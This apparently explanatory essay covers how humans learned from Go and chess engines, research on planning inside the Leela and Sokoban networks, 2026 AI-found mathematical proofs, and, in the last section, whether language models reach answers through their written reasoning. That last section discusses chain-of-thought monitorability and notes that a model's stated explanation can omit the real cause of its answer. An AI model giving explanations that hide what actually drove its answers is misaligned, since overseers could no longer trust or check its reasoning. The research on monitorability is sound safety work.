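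This is strong evidence that people can learn a machine's strategy from examples, keep it and pass it on. But "accept losses now for larger gains later" is a familiar idea that fits in a sentence. The participants didn't think of it in this task, just as the grandmaster didn't think of provoking the pawn. The experiment doesn't show how people would cope with a concept that took a paragraph to state, or one that nobody could state.

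### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for years, and their moves are on record. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare each move with the program's own choice. If KataGo gives its own move a 55% chance of winning and the human move 52%, the human move scores

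100 − (55 − 52) = 97.

Scores for Go players' moves changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong programs became public. Players also left known sequences earlier. The novel move in each game is the one that made its sequence of moves unlike any before it. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored 0.61 points worse than others on average, after adjusting for the player and the move number. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points. Ordinary moves had improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11.

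Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although memorised answers are much less useful there because 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from the program's own games to the record, as if someone had played them before AlphaGo. The rise in novelty hardly changed, though a sample of this size can't contain everything players saw while studying at home.

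The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that makes a causal link much more likely. Players with access to the new open-source software improved significantly, while those serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. The paper also summarises another study that found larger gains among younger players.

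Studying with these programs has made human play more like theirs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep increase since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Shin and colleagues' results suggest that people also learned something they could use in new positions. The results don't show whether people acquired the program's concepts or just stopped trusting some old rules, since either could explain why they played better when their moves differed from KataGo's.

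### Chess after AlphaZero

The evidence from chess is less encouraging. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million moves with the choices of Stockfish 16. The moves came from games played between 1985 and 2021 by the world's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors. The top players improved from about the mid-1990s until the early 2010s, then levelled off and got slightly worse at the end of the decade. Juniors improved most in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet became common. Neural-network engines produced no clear gain among the best players.

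Yet Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". Both could be true, since a new style need not be more accurate. The study also had little chance of detecting an effect on openings, because it left out the first ten moves of every game. And it ended early, given that DeepMind released only ten AlphaZero games in 2017 and another 200 a year later, and Stockfish adopted a neural network only in 2020.

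The difference between the games probably has a simpler explanation, though. Chess players had been training with superhuman engines since the mid-2000s, so AlphaZero gave them a different one to learn from, whereas Go players were getting their first. Much of the improvement in Go may therefore come simply from having reliable feedback, which would have helped even players who learned no new concepts.

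### Explaining an engine's move in words

Most players can't spend hours working through puzzles with a research team, and would like explanations of an engine's moves. In October 2026, Press and Golubev tested whether language models could explain Stockfish's moves. They gave a model positions that follow a good move and others that follow a weaker one. The model had to find a motif, a feature present after the good move and absent after the weaker one, and write it as a short program that returns true or false.

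The test then used 24 positions that the model had not seen. Eight came after the good move, while the player still had the advantage, and eight came after the weaker move. The other eight also came after the good move, but the player had since made a mistake and lost the advantage. These last eight reveal motifs that describe the board without explaining the advantage. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the good move from the weaker one but still be true after the advantage has gone. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

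Eight language models averaged between 3% and 17% when asked directly. One explanation from Anthropic's Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. Another, from Anthropic's Fable 5, required the two queens to be on particular squares. Both explanations fit the examples but scored zero. A few direct answers scored much higher. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 87.5% with a motif in which an advanced white bishop attacks a square next to Black's king.

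The scale is so harsh that random answers would score higher than any model's average. A program that answered at random would get about half of each group right, and the lowest of three such results averages about 35%. Real motifs can do worse than random because related positions share so many features. A motif about one pawn tends to give the same answer for a whole group, and if that answer is wrong, the motif scores zero. So the low averages probably reflect many complete failures mixed with some good explanations.

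Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has a model collect general motifs before it explains any move. The model proposes a motif, and the program counts how often it occurs in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. Being ahead in material, for example, occurs in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. After 100 rounds, the method picks the motifs that best fit the move being explained. This raised the averages to between 17% and 30%. Fable 5 went from the lowest score to the highest, so its poor direct answers can't have been due to a simple lack of chess knowledge.

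Many of the motifs BinProp found are ideas that people already teach, such as having more material, both bishops or a dangerous passed pawn. BinProp mostly translates the engine's preferences into concepts that people and machines share, whereas Schut and colleagues were looking for concepts that only the machine has. BinProp's explanations may not be faithful either. Press and Golubev say their score measures how well a motif separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning.

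Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with the direct ones and preferred BinProp's in 60% of 232 judgements. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 71%, so the true preference could be close to even. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. The comparison did not test whether either kind of explanation helped players find better moves.

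## Do game networks plan ahead or match patterns?

Game networks do some of both. On hard chess puzzles, the neural network in Leela Chess Zero represents moves that are two or more turns away, and these representations affect the move it chooses. But researchers have shown this mainly in sharp positions, and the network's last layers sometimes discard a winning move that earlier layers had found. The clearest case of learned planning is a smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have traced much of its planning algorithm in the weights.

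All of these networks choose moves without outside search, and Leela's policy network does so in a single pass. If that pass involves future moves, training must have built look-ahead into the weights. The alternative is that the network applies many rules of thumb about the current position, such as "a knight that attacks two pieces at once is probably good".

Look-ahead here means representing future moves along one line of play, whereas search compares several lines.

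### A knight sacrifice

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. The network is convenient to study because it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Its final score for a move depends only on the activations of the two squares where the piece starts and lands.

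In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, giving check, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. The capture moves the pawn off the h-file, where Black's king stands in the corner. White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move, counting both sides' moves. The sacrifice works only because of the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should have information about h4 while choosing the knight move.

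To find puzzles like this, the researchers started with 900,000 from Lichess. They discarded any in which a tiny network (390,000 weights) gave one of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the opponent's reply to be fairly predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

Their main method was activation patching. They altered each puzzle slightly by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece, choosing a change that made the winning move bad in Leela's output but barely affected the tiny network's output. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the winning move's probability falls, that square held information the network needed.

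The researchers measured the fall in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the winning move. Patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, which would turn a probability of 50% into 13%. They also recorded the largest fall from patching any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands. That fall averaged 0.55, which would turn 50% into 37%. In the example, h4 matters most in the middle layers and g6 in the last ones.

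In a transformer, attention heads carry information between squares, such as from h4 to g6. Each head assigns a weight to every pair of squares, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. One head in layer 12 often links the third move's square to the first move's. Setting the weight for that pair to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. This typically had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

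Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the third move was by a rook, for example, the researchers blocked the rook heads from passing on information from the rook's future square. In 60% of the longer puzzles, blocking the heads for the relevant piece cut the log odds by at least 1.5. The network was apparently using what the piece could do from a square it had not yet reached.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the square where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

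The patching results are strong evidence that Leela uses this information, since changing it changes the move. But the puzzles are unusual. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically because it captures a sacrificed piece, and the effects are weaker in the rest. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Jenner says that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. The experiments also followed only one line of play per puzzle. Jenner suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but notes that a network could instead check one promising line and, if it fails, fall back on a move that looks safe.

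### Could it be pattern recognition?

A commenter on Jenner's post argued that the network may only have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. It could first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can move back to h6 and block the check. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching h4 would hurt its performance too.

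The two explanations make different predictions about unfamiliar positions. Suppose no training game had ever included a bishop blocking this checkmate. A network that looked ahead could still foresee the block from what it had learned about rooks and bishops in general, while one that relied on the pattern would miss it and give up its knight for nothing.

Jenner doubted that there is a clean division between planning and pattern matching. A network might learn the pattern for these exact squares, or increasingly general patterns that cover their mirror image, rook checkmates on any file, any checkmate that a piece can block, or trapped queens as well as kings. The most general version is a pure search algorithm with no rules of thumb, which people don't use either. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, since it uses the same attention heads in a broad range of positions.

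The critic answered that calculation is a different activity from pattern matching, however general the patterns become. Chess players have to force themselves to calculate, and it shows them things that experience would not have led them to expect. The critic also said they would play the knight sacrifice instantly in a blitz game, without calculating. If so, a network that only matched patterns would still resemble a strong player deciding quickly.

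The critic then tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems with a single winning first move. Composers try to make such moves hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those in real games. Leela found slightly more than half of the moves. It solved long checkmates more often than short ones, although short ones should have been easier if it was calculating. It also gave White only about a 40% chance of winning in the checkmates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% in those it missed. If it had found the checkmates by calculating, its estimate should have jumped when it found one.

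Jenner thought these problems were so hard that Leela had often picked the right first move partly by luck. The paper had guarded against this by removing puzzles that the tiny network could solve. That is a good defence of the paper, but the test is still evidence against the idea that Leela routinely calculates to the end of a line. By then Jenner and the critic didn't disagree much. Jenner found it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and the critic accepted that the results would fit a mixture of look-ahead and pattern matching, with pattern matching playing the larger part.

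The critic also proposed a more direct test of whthe network looks ahead. Researchers would train one network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but leave one type of checkmate out of the prediction examples. If the network looks ahead, it could follow its own best moves to the end and predict the missing type anyway. Jenner expected the predictions to extend to the missing type if it was narrow, but thought this could happen just because the two outputs share most of the network. Success would therefore be hard to interpret, though a clear failure would support the critic's view.

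Evidence from other unfamiliar positions is mixed. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a transformer trained only to imitate chess moves. It reliably played legal moves in positions far from its training data, so it had learned the rules in a general form. But its strategy adapted only partly to Chess960 and to Horde, a variant in which one side has a mass of pawns, and it played worse than programs that search. Against people on Lichess, it did nearly as well at Chess960 as at ordinary chess, though people presumably also lose some of their familiar patterns in Chess960.

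### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied Jenner and colleagues' methods to longer sequences of moves in the same network. Probes could also predict the landing square of the fifth move and, much less accurately, the seventh.

The attention head in layer 12 helps with these later moves too. It responds mainly when the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves to a different square. This holds whether the sequence covers moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. We would expect a general procedure, more than a store of separate tricks, to reuse one mechanism at different distances.

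Other findings suggest that the network uses more specialised rules. The layer 12 head matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head is more active in lines that don't. In some kinds of puzzle, patching any single attention head has little effect. It isn't obvious why a general method of looking ahead would treat these cases differently.

Cruz also looked for evidence of search, using 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Leela gave each move a probability of around one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that Leela compares where the two lines lead, which would be very small-scale search. Cruz says the experiments can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

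### Forgotten puzzles

A network can also find a good move and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a technique called the logit lens to read Leela's move probabilities partway through its calculation. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passed the result to the network's usual output. The resulting player was rated 609 when they stopped after the first layer and 1670 after the fourteenth, compared with 2268 for the full network.

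In many puzzles, a middle layer of the network ranked the right move first, but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using difficulty filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate.

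Look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles, which suggests that a failure of look-ahead doesn't explain the errors. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect, and the same attention weight in layer 12 mattered. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final change usually came after that step.

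To see what changed, the researchers measured how each legal move would affect Stockfish 8's hand-written scores for king safety and threats, then averaged these effects, weighted by each layer's move probabilities. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's king and reduced the opponent's threats.

To test whether this late shift towards caution caused the errors, they used steering, which means adding a set of numbers to the network's activations. They chose numbers that made the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

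The 71.7% probably overstates how many solutions caution had suppressed. Puzzle solutions tend to be bold moves, so making the network bolder should help even when no layer had found the answer. In the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The difference is still good evidence that caution suppressed many solutions.

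Leela's training would not have rewarded these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, the most visited move was correct in 99.4% of them. The late shift is presumably useful in ordinary positions, since the last layer alone adds about 600 rating points.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, gave a newer Leela network further training and found that improving its tactics can weaken its general play. Training on puzzles alone produced the largest tactical gains but lowered the network's playing strength by about 260 Elo points. Self-play without search, with a penalty for dropping moves that the original network had rated highly, raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9% without reducing playing strength. The original network had ranked the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed.

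### What can a discovered algorithm predict?

Leela does not always play a checkmate that its look-ahead has found. Forgotten puzzles show this in thousands of positions. Look-ahead is one influence on the output, so predicting the move also requires knowing what else affects it and how strongly.

A wrong answer is also weak evidence that a network couldn't find the right one. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full Leela engine recovered the solutions to forgotten puzzles given enough search time, although the last layer's bias toward cautious moves made this take longer. Testing the network alone would have underestimated what it could contribute to a larger system.

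### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid of walls and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards, with no built-in model of what its moves would do. The network has three main layers and runs them three times before each move.

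The researchers set three conditions for planning: the network has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. Together, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if the network was still improving its plan.

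The researchers tested whether the network acted on these plans by building levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the player towards the long one. The player then solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. Redirecting a box worked in 56–81% of cases.

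Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a very similar network builds its routes. The plan is stored in channels, which are grids of activations with one number for each square. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a route as follows:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets by marking the first squares of a route at each end.
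2. Other weights extend these pieces a square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target.
3. An obstacle produces a negative number. The same weights carry it back along the route and erase the last few steps, so that another route can form.
4. Where two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold routes. When the researchers stopped those channels from storing information between steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The researchers still couldn't explain 21 of the channels.

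Taufeeque and colleagues could also use the algorithm to change what the network did. The network had trained on 10 × 10 grids, but after they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. The channels don't record how long a route is, even though training penalised every step. The network tends to take short routes because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

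Sokoban is an easier case than chess. Each square of the board has its own place in the network, a box moves one square at a time, and the network can extend a route as far as needed by running the same layers repeatedly. Leela has only 15 layers, each with its own weights, and some chess pieces can cross the board in one move.

### How humanlike is the planning?

The Sokoban network has learned a search method that closely resembles bidirectional search, a standard algorithm that searches forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. A person can follow this method, and may also work backwards from a target, but probably wouldn't extend routes for several boxes at once.

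Leela also seems to work on several possibilities in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Leela network's calculation into features and found the 100 that most affected each of its top two moves. On average, the two sets shared only about 13 features. Switching off a feature also affected other features for the same move more than those for the rival move. People, by contrast, calculate one line after another and can use what went wrong in one to choose the next.

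In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, White could give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 29% and a different capture 36%, whereas a person who had noticed the checkmate would play it. When the researchers removed White's own pawn on g2, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 92%. They attribute the low probability to too much weight on defence, much as Sandmann and colleagues do for forgotten puzzles.

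Leela's network is therefore best described as a mixture of planning and pattern matching. Like human planning, its look-ahead represents things such as where a piece will go and what it will attack from there. Cruz's puzzles with two good moves offer some evidence of learned search. But the specialised attention heads and the late shift towards caution look more like rules of thumb, and these can outweigh a checkmate the network has already found.

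## Are AI proofs found and written in ways mathematicians can follow?

Mathematicians have been able to follow most of the 2026 AI proofs they have studied closely, sometimes within days, although they usually reworked the argument first. These proofs rely heavily on known human methods, but we know much less about how the models found them. Most AI proofs have had far less attention.

A mathematical result can be certain even if nobody understands why it is true. So how a system found a proof, whether a computer can check it, and whether a person can understand it are separate questions.

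### What a computer check settles

A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. As Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, this takes so many steps that people generally leave the checking to software such as Lean. Users write both the theorem and the proof as code, and Lean checks that the proof follows the rules. But Lean can't check whether the code for the theorem means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it.

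A committee of five experts reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as well-defined mathematics. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were comparing the proof's Lean definitions with the standard ones. Three weeks later, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, but that the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced.

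At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. The result was certain before physicists understood it, and the committee still plans meetings to help them understand it.

### Searching formal steps or reasoning in prose

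DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. A "position" is the list of statements still to prove, and a "move" is a tactic, a command that simplifies a statement or splits it up. AlphaProof's network proposes tactics and estimates how far a position is from a finished proof, and it learns from the proofs that the search finds.

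Suppose the goal is to prove that 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for every *n*. The induction tactic replaces this with two goals, the case *n* = 0 and the step from *n* to *n* + 1. The search has to prove both, so the split helps only if it can prove the harder one. Lean checks each step, so a finished proof is sure to be valid. But people had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them.

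A language model instead works in ordinary mathematical prose. It writes a chain of thought in which it tries an idea, runs into a difficulty and tries another, then writes up a proof. It can move from geometry to number theory in a sentence, without first stating either as formal goals. Someone may translate the finished proof into Lean, often using another AI model.

Reasoning in prose can still involve a lot of search. One proof described below came from a session in which the model wrote 16 million tokens (words or parts of words), or about 12 million words at three quarters of a word per token. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take about 800 hours. OpenAI also used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Even if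 every sentence in such a record made sense, it would be impractical to read in full.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid, a point has 12 others at distance 5. Four are along the rows and columns, and eight are three steps one way and four the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these into unit distances. With better choices of distance, Erdős got about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that this happens even with the best arrangement of points.

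In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a simplified proof and their reactions to it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. We can treat a grid point as a number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Such numbers belong to a number field, which extends the fractions with the roots of a polynomial. This field has degree 2 because each of its numbers has two coordinates. The model used a sequence of fields of increasing degree, then projected their many-dimensional grids onto the plane.

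In the simplified proof, a field of degree 2*f* gives at most *C*^*f* points, and each point has on average at least *g*^*f* others at distance 1. Neither *C* nor *g* depends on *f*, and *g* is greater than 1. The average number of neighbours is therefore at least the number of points raised to the power

log *g* / log *C*,

however large the set. In one worked example this power is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed power above zero disproves the conjecture.

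Most of the ingredients were already in the literature, including a theorem by Golod and Shafarevich that supplies suitable fields. Experts were surprised that the conjecture was false and that this route worked. Will Sawin, one of the paper's nine authors, points out that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one field and take more and more of its points. This gives exactly Erdős's bound for every field, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. Another author, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

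Mathematicians understood the proof quickly. OpenAI announced it on 20 May, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an online discussion of the best possible exponent that began the next day. Sawin also simplified the argument. The model had balanced the properties of many primes at once, but he noticed that a single prime was enough.

The nine mathematicians also had access to the model's chain of thought, and they quote a few lines from it. In one, the model wrote that extremal examples might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and then, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Arul Shankar reports that the model quickly went through a vast array of ideas, mostly looking for counterexamples, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. A mathematician could recognise this way of working, if the chain of thought is faithful to what the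 model computed.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. If a certain determinant built from the map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, the map never sends two nearby points to the same point. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same point, however far apart they are. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable helped find a map in three variables that satisfies the determinant condition but sends three different points to the same point.

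In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map in the proof assistant Isabelle and note that Lean checks appeared on the day of the announcement. But the formula looks arbitrary. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complained that the AI had given no explanation. They could explain which terms appear in the formula, but not their coefficients.

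A day after the announcement, Terence Tao published a much fuller explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), which builds on geometric explanations that others had found. It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Three such pairs map to the cubic (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), because any of its three factors could be the linear one. Yet a small change to a cubic moves its roots only slightly, so if the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic, we can still tell which root belongs to which factor. Nearby pairs therefore give different cubics, once we fix how to scale the two factors.

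This gives a map with the right behaviour, but on a curved four-dimensional space. Tao then takes a three-dimensional slice, and one type of slice turns out to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He can verify this by calculation, but calls it a miracle because he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it. So even a leading mathematician's explanation has one step that readers can follow but that gives them little insight.

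Tao also thought that brute force was very unlikely to find the map. About 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, but three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients in total, 120 each. Fable therefore probably used some structure to narrow the search. It may not have used the structure Tao describes, because people worked that out afterwards from the answer.

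### A faster algorithm from old parts

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and a standard hypothesis held that no method could lower the exponent. A similar hypothesis held that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* points in a network requires about *n*³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude had discovered. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995.

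Both problems reduce to multiplying two long, thin matrices (tables of numbers) when only some entries of the result matter. Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks within blocks, ten levels deep, takes about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. Claude's algorithm uses a related identity by Arnold Schönhage, inside a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. It skips every branch of the calculation that doesn't contribute to a wanted entry, which saves work without changing the answer, as alpha-beta pruning does in chess.

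Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Schönhage's identity works partly because many of the wanted entries share the same branches. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found the faster algorithm during the 16-million-token session, which ran without human input.

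Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two researchers in September 2026, and their paper appeared in October. The researchers kept the core idea, presented it for non-experts, and replaced Claude's route from one of the problems to the matrix calculation with known routes. They also extended the algorithm to answer questions about single entries as they arrive. They used Claude to generate versions with slightly better exponents, but left these out because they were much more complicated. The published proof is readable partly because people chose a readable version over a slightly stronger result.

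### Are the methods human or alien?

The mathematical ideas used are clearly human. This is weaker evidence of humanlike reasoning than it would be for AlphaZero, because language models learn from human mathematics and we should expect them to use its concepts. But people also find many proofs by combining known ideas. Shankar called the unit distance argument a "very 'human' proof", though an extremely ingenious one. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that a suitable group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for it as they spent studying the model's proof, but nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group.

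*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second AI system, made up of many agents, that arrived at the central design of the unit distance proof over 15 rounds of exploration without internet access. The system's builders already knew that the conjecture was false when they ran the test, but the result still suggests that the idea was not peculiar to OpenAI's model.

Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, proposes measuring how hard a proof is to find by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. An expert who lacks a hint of *k* bits could try all 2^*k* possibilities, so the difficulty is roughly

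2^*k* + *t*,

where *t* is the time needed to complete the proof with the hint. A 10-bit hint replaces about a thousand attempts, and a 40-bit hint about a trillion. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs fairly short hints, such as "look for a counterexample". He suspects that the human proof of a related conjecture, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would need longer ones because it introduced more surprising ideas.

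On this account, the models' advantage is that they have broad knowledge and can spend a long time on unpromising ideas. That fits the unit distance and 3SUM results well. The search differs from human work mainly in how much the models try, although Gowers notes that each step of the written reasoning could have taken much more thought than is shown. The Jacobian result fits less clearly, because neither the formula nor Tao's later explanation shows how Fable reached the result.

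### Which proofs get explained?

The proofs that mathematicians have explained are a biased sample, because mathematicians are more likely to study a famous result with a short argument than an obscure one with a long argument. Victor Wang, another of the nine, says the unit distance proof might have been harder to check if it had been longer, because people might have been less willing to spend time on the details. Xena reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

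Experts may also accept results before they understand them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that an AI proof of one of his favourite open problems is correct, though he had not yet looked at it. As such proofs accumulate, mathematicians could come to rely on many theorems that nobody understands.

A fairer test would choose the problems before anyone has seen the AI proofs. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) did this with ten research problems whose solutions were unpublished. About 30 referees scored the AI answers separately for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work, without knowing which system had written them. But the organisers accepted only problems with human proofs of at most 12 pages, so the test can't show how readable AI proofs are when no short human proof exists.

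## Do language models reach their answers by the reasoning they write?

Language models reach some of their answers by the reasoning they write. A model has to write out the steps of a long calculation, so when it solves a hard problem step by step, its answer depends on at least part of what it writes. But a model can add two numbers, or adopt an answer the user suggested, without writing down how it did so, and its explanation can then leave out the real cause. Models can also do more without written reasoning than they used to.

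### Why a long calculation passes through the text

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it runs its whole network once, through a fixed number of layers in order. When layer 10 works on the newest token, it can use what layer 9 computed for every token so far, but nothing that layer 30 computed. Layer 30's results can reach layer 10 only by affecting which token the model writes, because that token becomes part of the input for the next run. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) used this limit to argue that models have to write out their reasoning when a task is hard enough.

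Suppose a problem starts with the number 7 and gives 200 instructions, each applied to the result of the one before. If every instruction takes at least one layer and no shortcut combines them, a network with 60 layers can't finish in one run. If it writes down the result after each instruction, it needs to carry out only one instruction per run.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of basic operations, each depending on the last, that a model can carry out without passing through something a person can read. Operations that can happen side by side don't lengthen the chain. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three steps: four pairs, then two, then one. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the depth is at most

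11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*,

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, this gives 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, so the hidden chain between one token and the next hardly grows. Each written token starts a new chain, however, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens could in principle carry out more than 11 million steps in a row. These are upper limits, and a trained network probably makes much poorer use of its layers.

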